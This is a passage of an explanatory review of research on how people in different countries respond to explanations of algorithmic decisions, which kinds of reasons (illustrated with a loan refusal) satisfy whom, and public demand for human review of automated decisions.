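The agreement on explainability is the best available evidence that explanations can increase trust in very different political systems. The disagreement about accessibility is harder to interpret. Chinese participants may have valued openness more because they were less used to it, but the two samples might also have differed in ways unrelated to country, and one experiment in each place is not enough to tell.

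Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, covered far more countries and found that explanations made no overall difference. They analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries, who read 12 short scenarios. Six were low-stakes, such as an algorithm recommending restaurants or music, and six were high-stakes, such as an algorithm helping to choose job candidates, inform court decisions or prioritise patients for care. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust each algorithm and to recommend it. Each person saw an added sentence of explanation in either the low-stakes or the high-stakes scenarios.

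In the hiring scenario, the whole explanation was: "The algorithm uses clustering statistical techniques and has shown high predictability when selecting candidates." Even a reader who knows that clustering means grouping similar cases learns very little from this about why the software picked these candidates. The rest of the sentence is a claim about accuracy. The null result therefore applies to explanations that name a method and say it is accurate. It is very weak evidence about explanations that tell people what counted for or against a candidate.

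The detailed results support this reading. Participants also answered 14 questions that tested their knowledge of statistics. Based on the coefficients that Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues report, when the stakes were low, the sentence raised trust by an estimated 0.26 points among people who got every question right (own calculation). It lowered trust by about 0.11 points among people who got every question wrong, though that drop may be due to chance. When the stakes were high, the sentence made little difference at any level of knowledge. It seems to have raised trust only among people who could understand it, and only when the stakes were low. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that the jargon may have been too unfamiliar.

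Clearer explanations can also fail to increase acceptance or trust. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments by economists. In one, by Dargnies and colleagues, people learned how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics, but this did not make them more willing to accept it. In another, by Schmidt and colleagues, people saw which words had led a model to classify a film review as it did, or how confident the model was. This sometimes reduced trust because the model's logic looked odd to them.

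The 20-country study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues can't show whether explanations work better in some places than in others. Its statistical model allows overall trust to vary by country but estimates a single effect of the explanation for all of them. If the explanation had raised trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, the two effects could have cancelled out. Overall trust differed little between countries. People in Japan, Britain and the United States trusted the algorithms significantly less than people in Armenia, the baseline country, but by no more than 0.24 points on the five-point scale.

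The choice of participants may have kept these differences small. The researchers recruited through social media, and the average age was 26. Young social media users in different countries may have more in common with each other than with older people in their own countries. The researchers also excluded 1,339 of the original 3,260 people because their answers were incomplete, which left an average of fewer than 100 people per country.

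### Whether demand varies more than willingness to delegate

The hospital survey allows a fair comparison because it asked the same patients about comprehensibility and trust. Patients' continents account for about 2.2% of the variation in whether they chose the comprehensible AI and about 2.4% of the variation in whether they would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision (own calculations from the percentages and the number of patients on each continent). The difference is negligible. These figures can't be compared with the 8% country share in the 35-country survey of willingness, because averaging by continent removes most of the differences between countries.

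The figure for demand is probably more reliable than the one for trust. Patients chose between two versions of an AI, so a habit of agreeing with statements could not affect the result. The question about vital decisions asked them to agree or disagree with a statement in favour of AI, so this habit could have inflated the trust figure on some continents.

For some uses of AI, acceptance varies much more between regions than the demand for comprehensible AI did in the hospital survey, where the largest gap between continents was about 0.4 standard deviations. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), about 600 people in China, Europe and the United States rated several forms of traffic surveillance. Acceptance of AI surveillance was about 1.0 standard deviation higher among Chinese participants than among Europeans, and 1.3 higher than among Americans. When the system also shamed offenders in public,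 the gaps grew to 1.8 and 1.6.

Surveillance is an extreme case, since people's views of it depend heavily on how they feel about the police and the state. But the comparison suggests that people in different countries disagree more about what machines should be allowed to do than about whether machines should be understandable. This evidence covers only what people say. Nobody has yet shown how much countries differ in how often people open an explanation, or in how much it changes their minds.

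### Whether acceptance is a good measure of an explanation

Most of these experiments count an explanation as a success if people trust or accept the machine more afterwards, but people may also come to accept a bad machine. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants used a more accurate and a less accurate system, and were more accepting even of the less accurate one if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. This finding is only suggestive, because the sample was moderate in size and the study relied on self-reported trust.

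*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington that supports the same conclusion. In the study, 228 experienced professionals evaluated proposals for innovations. Those who received recommendations with reasons made worse decisions than those who received only the recommendations. A fluent argument can persuade people to follow advice they would otherwise have questioned.

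Irlenbusch proposes judging transparency by whether it helps people recognise when to rely on AI, refuse it or challenge it. In the earlier example, an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user follows 60 of its answers at random, 48 of them right. She uses her own judgement on the remaining questions and is right half the time, so she gets 68 right in total. If a persuasive explanation leads her to follow 80 answers, still at random, her total rises to 74. If an informative explanation leads her to follow 60 answers that are all right, her total rises to 80. A researcher who measured only how many answers she followed would conclude that the persuasive explanation worked and the informative one had no effect.

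Greater acceptance still helped her somewhat in this example because the assistant was better than she was. If researchers already know that a machine outperforms its user, a rise in acceptance is reasonable evidence that an explanation helped. They rarely know this for loan decisions or advice on family quarrels, where people also disagree about what a good outcome would be.

An explanation can succeed by making people less willing to accept a decision. Chan's participants overrode the AI more often once they learned that it penalised women and non-White borrowers. An explanation that reveals a mistake also gives people a reason to appeal. Pamuk's *Beyond transparency* argues that explanations of government algorithms should help the public scrutinise the power behind them and assign responsibility for it. A similar standard could apply to private lenders. An explanation that helped OQ prove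 that her file contained a false entry would have been successful, even though it would have made her less willing to accept the refusal.

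## Which kinds of reason satisfy whom

Most experiments on explanations compare giving a reason with giving none, so they can't show whether a different reason would have worked better. A lender explaining a refusal, for example, still has to choose which reason to cite. Psychologists have found that people in different countries tend to explain other people's behaviour differently, and some researchers infer that they may also want different kinds of reason from a machine. This is plausible, but hardly any of the evidence comes from experiments with machines.

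### The loan refusal in seven forms

The invented applicant from earlier has an income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The lender could tell her any of the following.

| What the reason cites | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| The factors weighed | "The model gave most weight to your two defaults and some to your low income." |
| A rule | "We do not lend to anyone with two defaults in the past year." |
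| Similar past cases | "Of every 100 borrowers with a record like yours, about 80 failed to repay." |
| Her own circumstances | "You fell behind while you were ill, and your income leaves little for repayments." |
| The machine's role or task | "The system's task is to pick out risky applications, and yours is one." |
| Authority | "Our credit specialists built the system and the regulator has examined it." |
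| The good the decision serves | "The refusal protects you from a debt you probably could not afford." |

The reply about factors is an explanation, and the reply about protecting her is a justification. A rule explains the refusal if the software applied it, and helps justify the refusal if the rule is sensible. Citing an authority gives her no information about her case, but it does give her grounds to believe that somebody competent could explain and defend the decision.

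A lender can't simply pick the reply a customer would like best. The reply about her illness is unfaithful if nobody at the lender knew she had been ill, and the reply about the rule is unfaithful if the model only added up points.

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), the philosophers Peters and Carman use the coarser division into internalist and externalist explanations. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024) gives an externalist example, in which a driver stops at a traffic light because of the rules of the road. An internalist explanation might cite the driver's belief that the light was red. On this division, the reply about factors is internalist, while the replies about the rule, the task and the applicant's circumstances are externalist. A reply about similar past cases is internalist if the machine reports its confidence, and externalist if it reports only what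 happened to the other borrowers.

Preferences among such reasons vary widely even within one country. Ahn and colleagues (2025) asked 698 Americans to rank six styles of explanation. For a refused loan, the most popular were those that said what would have changed the result and those that compared the applicant with a successful one. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covered loan applications and targeted advertising, found that users did not much like being told what would have changed a result unless the result was bad for them. The same person may therefore want one kind of reason after a refusal and another after an approval, so researchers comparing countries have to hold the outcome constant.

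The chance to ask questions may matter as much as the kind of reason. In the loan-approval task of *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with a contextual one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Trust differed more between basic and interactive explanations than between no explanation and a basic one. However, these participants were deciding on other people's loans, and a refused applicant might have different priorities.

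### Inner and outer causes of behaviour

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross coined the term *fundamental attribution error* for the habit of explaining people's behavior by their personality while overlooking their circumstances. For example, people might assume that a driver who cuts in is rude, without considering that she may be hurrying to a hospital. Most of the early evidence came from Western participants, so it was unclear whether people elsewhere make the same mistake.

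Miller (1984) compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's behaviour. The Americans cited personality or attitudes in a larger share of their explanations. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook chart of the data, shows a wider gap among adults than among children. The Goethe-Institut reports that American children between 8 and 11 blamed the other person's personality in 13% of their explanations, and 15-year-olds in 30%. The wider gap among adults suggests that people learn this way of explaining behaviour from those around them.

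*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) added three studies of Americans and Chinese people. In the first, high-school students watched a fish moving in relation to other fish, and the Chinese students were more likely than the Americans to think the other fish were driving its movement. The second compared how American newspapers in English and in Chinese covered two murders, in which a Chinese student shot his academic adviser and an American postman shot his supervisor. The English-language papers wrote more about the killers' characters and the Chinese-language papers more about their situations. In the third, American and Chinese graduate students rated how far 9 personal and 19 situational factors had caused each murder. The Americans rated the personal factors higher than the Chinese did and the situational factors lower.

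Based on such results, *Cultural Variations in Cognition* reported that the fundamental attribution error does not occur in India, China and Japan. Later work doesn't support such a strong claim. Lien, Chu and colleagues (2006), in *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* ("Are Chinese people free of the fundamental and ultimate attribution errors?"), pointed out that the Chinese students in the murder study were living in the United States. Newcomers with little money and few contacts feel the pressure of circumstances more than most people, which may make them quicker to see it in other people's lives. The two stories also differed in ways unrelated to nationality. For example, the postman's supervisor had mocked him, and his colleagues disliked how the supervisor ran the office.

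Lien and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 88 students in Taiwan, using a Taiwanese and an American version of each killer. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated personal factors at 4.1 on average and situational ones at 3.8, the reverse of what the original theory predicts. The story mattered more than the killer's nationality. Personal factors averaged 4.6 and situational ones 3.8 for the student's crime, compared with 3.6 and 3.8 for the postman's, a difference that could be due to chance.

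Lien and colleagues argue that circumstances include pressures against an action as well as towards it. In a society with a strong norm against harming one's teacher, someone who pays close attention to that norm may decide that only a very unusual person would break it. Sensitivity to context can therefore lead people to blame character, so Lien and colleagues do not conclude that Taiwanese people ignore circumstances.

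Other experiments that they review give a similarly mixed picture:

- Koreans were more responsive than Americans to how much change a person was carrying when they predicted whether that person would lend someone a bus fare.
- Students in Taiwan and Hong Kong did not differ significantly from Americans in how far they inferred a person's attitudes and abilities from behaviour, and their own individualism or collectivism made no difference.
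- Koreans and Americans both assumed that a writer believed what an essay argued, even after learning that someone else had assigned the position. Koreans did so less than Americans once they had written such an essay to order themselves.
- When the essay was short and unconvincing, Japanese participants made the assumption less than Americans, but when it was long and persuasive both groups made it.

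Newspaper explanations also differ across cultures in some cases but not others. *News reporting in the West and the East* compared *The New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun* and found a cultural difference in how they explained crimes by adults, but none in how they explained youth crime or media scandals.

East Asians seem to notice circumstances more readily in many settings, but whether they explain behaviour by circumstances depends on the case and on whose side they are on. Lien and colleagues asked Taiwanese students why James Soong had lost the 2000 presidential election. On a scale from 0 to 100, students who did not support him rated his personal qualities at 69 as a cause, while his supporters rated them at 58 and put more weight on circumstances. A borrower and a lender, wherever they live, may disagree in much the same way about why the borrower defaulted.

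### Rules, resemblance and having to give reasons

Richard Nisbett and colleagues proposed a broader theory. They describe Western thought as *analytic*, meaning that people separate a thing from its surroundings, put it in a category and apply the rules for that category. They describe East Asian thought as *holistic*, with more attention to relationships and the whole scene. If this carries over to reasons given by machines, people in the United States should be relatively receptive to "we do not lend to anyone with two defaults", and people in Korea to "most borrowers with a record like yours failed to repay".

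Norenzayan, Smith, Kim and Nisbett (2002) tested the claim about rules and resemblance with drawings of objects such as flowers. Participants saw a single flower and two groups of flowers. Every flower in one group shared one feature with the single flower, such as stem shape, while those in the other group looked more like it overall. European Americans were more likely than Chinese and Korean students to match by the one shared feature. But the cultural groups reasoned alike on tasks where the rule and the general impression led to the same answer.

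This result has not held up well. *Do Americans Have a Preference for Rule-Based Classification?* (Murphy, Bosch and Kim, 2017) reports five experiments using versions of the task, in which Americans consistently preferred overall resemblance. In a sixth experiment, Korean students mostly followed the single feature when the instructions asked them to classify the flower. Comparisons with a successful applicant were also popular with the Americans studied by Ahn and colleagues, which fits poorly with the idea that Americans want rules, although a comparison with one successful applicant is not quite the same as an appeal to many similar cases.

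*Reasons as Carriers of Culture* (Briley, Morris and Simonson, 2000) suggests that culture affects choices mainly when people have to explain them. The researchers asked people in Hong Kong and North America to choose between products that traded off qualities such as quality and price, where one option was a compromise between the extremes. The two groups chose the compromise about equally often when nobody asked for a reason, but when they had to explain their choice, people in Hong Kong became more likely to compromise and North Americans less likely. Briley and colleagues think that being asked for a reason brings to mind cultural principles, such as the East Asian advice to seek the middle way.

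If that is right, cultural differences in which reasons people accept from machines may depend on who else will hear those reasons. An applicant who reads a loan refusal alone on her phone may want whatever reason helps her get the next loan, whether she lives in Seoul or Chicago. If she has to explain the refusal to her parents, she needs a reason they will respect, and local ideas about good reasons could then matter much more. The experiment was about shopping, so this is only a hypothesis about machines.

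### The argument that machine explanations suit Western users

Peters and Carman build on the attribution research to criticise explainable AI, which develops ways to make the outputs of opaque models understandable. They start from the premise that people in individualist cultures mainly explain behaviour by inner features such as beliefs and character, while people in collectivist cultures give more weight to external factors such as roles, norms and circumstances. For example, someone who favours externalist explanations will say that a nurse is helping a patient because of her duties, not her kindness.

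Their next premise is that machine explanations are mostly internalist. Many designers believe that ordinary users want a machine to explain its output the way people explain each other's behavior, by citing something like beliefs and desires. Peters and Carman reply that not everyone explains behavior that way. They conclude that many users in collectivist cultures, which by one estimate contain 70% of the world's population, may find the usual explanations unsatisfactory and trust them less.

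They searched for studies published between January 2012 and July 2022 in which people responded to explanations of AI decisions, and found 206. Of these, 88.8% focused on internalist explanations, and only seven (3.4%) considered explanations that cited factors such as social rules, contexts or functions. Almost half did not report which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% included only participants from WEIRD countries and 8.4% included no one from them. Yet 70.1% of these 107 drew conclusions about people or users in general. In 93.7% of all 206 studies, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might limit how far their results applied.

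These figures are strong evidence that the field has neglected culture, but weaker evidence that users are poorly served, because they describe what researchers tested, not what lenders or hospitals tell people. A bank's letter, for example, may well cite its credit policy. The review also ends a few months before ChatGPT's release, and a chat assistant can give any of the seven kinds of reason in reply to a single question.

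None of the 206 studies compared how people from different cultures respond to internalist and externalist explanations, and Peters and Carman write that the data to tell whether responses differ do not yet exist. They also warn that dividing cultures into individualist and collectivist can stereotype people, and that users' preferences may depend on what the system is for.

*The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception of the AI Chatbot* (Said, Kang and Potinteu) seems to be the closest test since then. It had 297 people in Germany and South Korea use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and varied how much "contextual information" the chatbot's explanations contained. Koreans trusted the chatbot more and saw AI as more of an opportunity. People trusted it less on disputed topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The conference abstract says the effect of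 the explanations depended on the country and the topic, but does not give the direction. The study did not vary whether an explanation cited the model's workings or a norm.

*A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) draws on twenty months of fieldwork, mainly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. In the Nigerian capital, currency dealers used an app to forecast black-market exchange rates. Some wished they knew the developers' names, because customers asked where the forecasts came from and the developers' prestige could have reassured them. Studies of explainable AI rarely consider this kind of reason, which rests on authority.

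The dealers could not inspect the app or reach its makers, and it is sensible to ask about an expert's reputation when nothing else can be checked. They also needed a reason to give customers, much like the shoppers who had to explain their choices. Their interest in expert reputation therefore doesn't imply that Nigerians have a special preference for authority.

The Kenyan cattle herders whom Effoduh met needed something closer to an internalist explanation, although on the simplest reading of the cultural argument they should have preferred an externalist one. Their image-recognition software often labelled cows of local breeds as undernourished. The herders suspected that it did not suit local conditions, and the platform's "optimal" weight template did resemble heavier Western breeds such as the Holstein, but they could not confirm the cause. An account of the factors behind each diagnosis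 could have shown them how much the template contributed to it, while an appeal to veterinary norms would have concealed the mistake.

Sometimes people reject a machine's reason because the machine lacks relevant information, not because it explains itself badly. In Kenya many people save and borrow through a *chama*, an informal group whose members pay into a common fund. Effoduh found no credit-scoring tool in sub-Saharan Africa that could explain the creditworthiness people show by taking part in such a group. A woman who has paid into her chama every month for ten years will probably reject any reason that leaves out those payments, whether it is based on the model's weights or the bank's rules.

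A women's health organisation in Tanzania made up for its AI system's poor explanations by having people explain the results. The system interpreted ultrasound videos, and some pregnant women became worried when it flagged a concern or changed an assessment without explanation. Staff and volunteers, many of them local midwives, learned how the system worked and then explained its measurements and possible errors in Swahili. They could adapt the kind of reason they gave to each woman, so it is hard to tell which kind reassured the women.

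### From explaining people to explaining machines

Even if cultural differences in explaining human behaviour were large and reliable, they might not apply to machines. In *Culture and Cause*, American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events, such as fish moving together, but not in how they saw the causes of physical events. Whether such differences extend to a lending model may therefore depend largely on whether people see its behaviour as social or physical. Someone who regards the model as a piece of equipment may want to know how it works, whatever she thinks about human character.

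Some research suggests that people treat AI somewhat as they treat one another. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people project their own beliefs onto an AI and judge its explanation against the one they would have given. If so, someone who explains conduct by roles and rules may find a list of weights strange. Bramley, Lucas, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) studied how people explain a self-driving car's actions. They distinguish mechanistic explanations (what in the car produced the action), teleological ones (what the action was for) and counterfactual ones (what would have made the car act otherwise). People rated teleological explanations more highly than counterfactual ones. This fits the idea that people look for purposes in machines too, but it does not show whether that tendency varies between countries.

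Loans are also harder to interpret because there are two behaviours to explain, the applicant's missed payments and the machine's refusal. The murder studies asked people to explain a person's actions, so the missed payments are the closer parallel. Someone who thinks in terms of circumstances may care most that the model takes the applicant's illness into account, and care little about how the model's workings are explained. That person would be asking for a better decision rather than a different style of explanation. This resembles uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm overlooks what is special about a person, although researchers usually link that worry to individualism.

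Collectivist users might want less explanation rather than a different kind. *Eastern ease and Western worries* (2025) studied acceptance of autonomous "black-box" technologies and found that individualism and collectivism affect it partly because individualist users have a stronger need to feel in control of the technology. If that need drives the demand for reasons, changing an explanation from internalist to externalist would do little for people who were not troubled by the black box. The hospital survey gives this idea only limited support, because most patients in Asia chose the comprehensible AI, though by a smaller majority than elsewhere.

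Research on robots offers more direct evidence about justification. In *A Robot's Justifications, but Not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*, Malle and Phillips (2023) found that people criticised a robot less for a decision they might object to when it justified the decision by appealing to a norm. Merely explaining its reasons did not have this effect. By analogy, telling the applicant which factors counted against her would reduce her anger less than telling her why lenders ought to refuse people in her position. But robots in moral conflicts are very different from credit scores, and less blame, like greater acceptance, is not always good.

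One comparison of the United States and Japan suggests that people in both countries judge machines' conduct by similar standards. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) gave participants a dilemma in which an agent could save several people by sacrificing one. Earlier American studies had found that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act, and Japanese participants responded similarly. This counts against a deep divide between East and West in moral reactions to machines. However, the study concerns what the robot did, and two groups can agree about that while disagreeing about which excuses are acceptable.

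### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would give people in many countries the same refusal with different reasons. Participants could apply online for a small sum of real money, which a computer program would grant or refuse based on a short file. Each refused person would receive one of the seven kinds of reason at random. Half would be told that software had decided, and half that a human officer had. If a cultural difference appeared with the officer but not with the software, then findings about reasons given by people would not carry over to machines.

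The reasons would have to contain the same facts, but some of the pairs of explanations that Peters and Carman propose for such a test differ in more than style. In one pair, the internalist version gives the machine's confidence in its answer, while the externalist version states instead that the answer is correct because the machine's task is to find the most likely result. A reader might prefer the internalist version just because it includes the machine's confidence. In another pair, an app recommends an exercise to a user because it "thinks" the level is right, or because the level suited most users like her. Here the externalist version provides better evidence. Researchers could avoid such problems by mentioning the same two defaults and the same income in every version, and by making each version true of the program. Writers in each country should also adapt the wording, since a literal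 translation can sound rude or evasive.

Some participants should have to pass the reason on to a relative or friend, to test whether cultural differences grow when people must defend a decision to others. Some files should also contain a false entry. A good reason would lead people to contest refusals based on false entries and accept sound ones, whereas a reason that merely soothed them would lead them to accept both.

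Nationality alone would be a poor measure of culture. Peters and Carman recommend asking separately about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and the relevant values, and checking which best predicts people's responses. If collectivism explains the differences between countries, more collectivist people should also favour externalist reasons within each country. If only the national averages differ, law, banking habits or experience of AI could be responsible instead.

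Such a study would have to be large, because it looks for a difference between differences. Suppose that an externalist reason raises satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations in Germany and by 0.3 in South Korea, so that the cultural effect is 0.2. With two countries, two kinds of reason and *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error of that effect is 2/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for significance, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error:

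- 0.2 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*
- √*n* = 28
- *n* = 784

That makes about 3,100 people for two countries and two reasons. With 297 people in four equal groups, as in a simplified version of the German and Korean study, the cultural effect would have to be about 0.65 standard deviations for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it. Asking each person to judge several reasons would reduce the number of people needed, but participants could then compare the versions and guess what the researchers were looking for.

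## Human review: what people want and what laws grant

If OQ's SCHUFA file contained false entries, as she said, she needed someone who could look into them and change the result, because a better reason would not have got her the loan. Many people want a human involved even when they have no mistake to report. In the hospital survey, most patients wanted doctors to make the final decision, even though the question assumed the AI was about as accurate.

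Nearly all the research on people's desire for human review comes from Europe and the United States, with a little from China and almost none from Africa or Latin America. Legal rights are more widespread, since Brazil, China and South Korea have all passed rules on automated decisions.

### What a human offers besides accuracy

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma et al., 2025) describes two arguments for involving a human. Some legal scholars think it protects human dignity, because a person is more than the data an organisation holds about her. The other argument is that officials who deal with the public can use discretion. They interpret a policy as they apply it, and can allow for circumstances its writers did not foresee. An algorithm puts each case on one side of a boundary, and any correction comes afterwards. This matters most in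 public services, because a customer who dislikes one bank can try another, but an asylum seeker can't choose a different immigration authority.

Ordinary people make similar points. Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, asked 958 Dutch adults whether a human or a computer would make the fairer decision, and why. One person said that an AI would fine a driver who ran a red light, while a human could take a medical emergency into account. Others mentioned eye contact or human dignity.

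Emotion came up most often, in about a quarter of the answers, and people disagreed about whether it makes decisions fairer. Some applicants may hope for compassion that others would see as favouritism. Of the 585 people who clearly chose one side, 22% said AI would be fairer and mentioned its lack of emotion, while 9% said humans would be fairer and mentioned that they have emotions.

People may also want someone to hold responsible. In March 2026 the president of China's Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). This concern may vary by country. In the drone experiment, participants from OECD countries held the AI much less responsible than the human expert, while Indian participants held the two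 almost equally responsible. People who think a machine can be blamed may worry less that nobody will answer for its decision.

A human reviewer does not guarantee any of these things. A reviewer who never contacts the applicant gives her no voice, and one who must follow the score has no discretion. A machine might also give people a voice, if it can take account of what they tell it.

### Being denied a say

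Psychologists use the term *procedural justice* for the fairness of how a decision is made, rather than the fairness of its result. One of their most reliable findings is that people react worse to a decision if they had little say in it. Most of the early evidence was American. Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, predicted that the effect would be weaker in countries with high power distance, because people there would not expect superiors to consult them.

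In their first study, business students in New York and trade students in three Chinese cities imagined working for a company that was reorganising. Some read that a new manager repeatedly asked staff for their views before deciding, while others read that the manager decided alone and then announced the result. All rated how committed they would feel to the company. The second study compared American and Mexican students in the same way.

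| Study and scale | Country | Commitment with a say | Commitment without a say | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 1 to 5 | United States | 3.57 | 2.63 | 0.94 |
| First study, 1 to 5 | China | 3.60 | 3.27 | 0.33 |
| Second study, 1 to 7 | United States | 4.56 | 3.05 | 1.51 |
| Second study, 1 to 7 | Mexico | 4.81 | 3.80 | 1.01 |

People in all three countries were less committed when they had no say. The drop was about a third as large among Chinese students as among Americans, and about two-thirds as large among Mexicans. When people had a say, commitment hardly differed between the groups. In a third study, students in Germany and Hong Kong answered questions about a recent real dispute of their own. Those who felt they had been heard were more satisfied with the outcome, and this correlation was stronger in Germany (0.70) than in Hong Kong (0.50).

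Brockner and colleagues also measured how much each person accepted hierarchy, for example by asking whether people are better off not questioning those in authority. In the second and third studies, this belief predicted how much a person cared about having a say, and once the researchers accounted for it, nationality no longer made a significant difference. The first study could not separate the effect of this belief from that of nationality.

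The fourth study covered 253 employees of one pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou. Among employees who accepted hierarchy less, those who felt they had more say were more committed to the company, more satisfied and keener to stay, but having a say made almost no difference among those who accepted hierarchy more. Some Chinese employees may therefore react to having a say more like the average American than like some of their own colleagues.

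Differences in the effect of voice by power distance or nationality accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in people's responses. Brockner and colleagues also cite two studies by Lind, Tyler and Huo in which having a say was linked equally strongly to perceived fairness in cultures with high and low power distance.

Situations can have the same effect as national culture. Van den Bos, Brockner and van den Oudenalder randomly assigned some participants to conditions that went against their own culture. When either the national culture or cues in the situation emphasised high power distance, people reacted less strongly to being denied a say. A formal court letter might therefore make a Dutch applicant less likely to expect a hearing, and a friendly chat window might make a Chinese applicant more likely to expect one.

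People who care less about having a say may still care about other aspects of fairness. In *Voice or Consistency?*, Summereder, Streicher and Batinic (2014) compared having a say with consistency, which means using the same procedure for everyone and over time. Their 258 participants were students from ten countries at universities in Austria and Australia. Having a say affected only students from countries with low power distance, while consistency also mattered to those from countries with high power distance. A second study, of 161 people in a single country, gave the same result. Some countries in the first study had few participants, with only four from the Philippines, and many of the Asian participants had chosen to study abroad.

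None of these experiments involved a machine, but they suggest a hypothesis about automated decisions. Software can apply one rule to every applicant more reliably than a group of loan officers can. Someone who mainly wants consistency may therefore already be satisfied with an automated decision, and a human reviewer who makes exceptions could seem less fair to her. Someone who mainly wants to be heard would see the same reviewer as an improvement. Researchers could test this by telling people in several countries that a lender's reviewers sometimes make exceptions and asking whether that makes the lender fairer.

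### Judged by an algorithm or by a person

The largest survey on this choice, reported in *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019), was conducted online in September and October 2018 with 10,960 people in all 28 countries then in the EU. Respondents chose between two statements. One began "I prefer that algorithms judge me instead of humans" and added that algorithms make more objective decisions, the same for everyone. The other was that algorithms might be objective, but the respondent would feel uneasy and preferred humans. Of the respondents, 64% chose humans and 16% chose algorithms.

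The question tied each preference to a particular reason. Someone who wanted a human judge because she thought algorithms were biased had to agree that algorithms might be objective. Only one option mentioned unease, which may have attracted people who felt vaguely uncomfortable. Although 48% of respondents did not know what an algorithm was, ignorance does not explain the result, because 60% of those who said they knew a lot about algorithms also preferred humans.

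People in the six largest countries gave similar answers. The share who preferred humans ranged from 54%, in the United Kingdom, to 71%. With a range that narrow, country can explain at most about 3% of the variation between individuals in those six countries (own calculation). Country also explained little of the variation in the surveys of delegation.

Only a minority of people wanted to exclude computers altogether. In Grzymek and Puntschuh's survey, 19% wanted a human to assess creditworthiness without any computer-based suggestions, 27% wanted the same for shortlisting job applicants, and 38% for diagnosing disease. Half of all respondents supported a right to a second opinion from a human, more than supported any of the other six safeguards, while 28% wanted to ban decisions made by computers alone. Poles had the most favourable view of algorithms among the six countries, yet 38% of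 them supported such a ban, compared with 21% in the UK.

In the Dutch study, 30% of respondents gave no clear answer. Among the rest, 54% thought AI would make the fairer decision and 33% thought a human would. Differences in wording probably explain much of the apparent conflict with the European survey. Helberger and colleagues asked who would be fairer, while the European survey asked whom people would rather be judged by. Someone may believe that a computer would treat everyone more equally and still want a human to decide her own case, perhaps because she hopes for an exception.

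Evidence from China suggests that such preferences depend partly on a person's place in society. *Who Prefers AI to Humans?* uses a 2021 survey that asked 1,042 urban residents whether they would prefer an AI or a human to assess their credit. It links their preferences to their cultural and political capital, roughly the advantages people get from education and political standing. People with good connections may have more to gain from a human decider than people without them.

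The alternative to a machine's decision is sometimes a long wait for a human one. *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* (Judicature International, 2021) describes research by Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen, who surveyed roughly 1,000 Chinese internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They found that technology was helping courts clear backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes. European surveys usually leave out delay and expense. Respondents might answer differently if they had to choose between a machine's ruling this week and a judge's ruling next year.

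### How much human involvement is enough

In practice, few decisions are wholly human or wholly automatic. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared four arrangements. They ran the study at a German research institute but recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Each person read about a police force predicting where violent crime would occur, a school choosing its students and an immigration office placing refugees. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7, without being told the outcome of any particular case.

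| Who decides | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A human, who always does their own analysis and also sees the computer's | 5.20 |
| A human, without a computer | 4.89 |
| A human, who usually relies on the computer and only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| A computer, which no human can override | 4.64 |

People rated the combination of a computer and a diligent human as fairest, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. They rated the computer on its own lowest, but still above the middle of the scale. Limited human involvement removed most of the drop in ratings from using a machine. People rated the human who usually went along with the computer about as fair as the human who worked alone, and the small difference between them could be due to chance.

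Yurrita and colleagues found a larger benefit from human involvement. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 online participants a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's assessment led straight to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the second version as more able, benevolent and honest, but its average benevolence score was still below neutral, at −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for the version without the civil servant.

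Two earlier studies found no significant advantage to having a human supervise the AI's decisions or step in when the AI was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people are more impressed when the AI only advises and a human clearly makes the decision. This is plausible, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave some credit even to a human who seldom did their own analysis. The studies also differed in their scenarios and questions, so the division of labour may not be the whole explanation.

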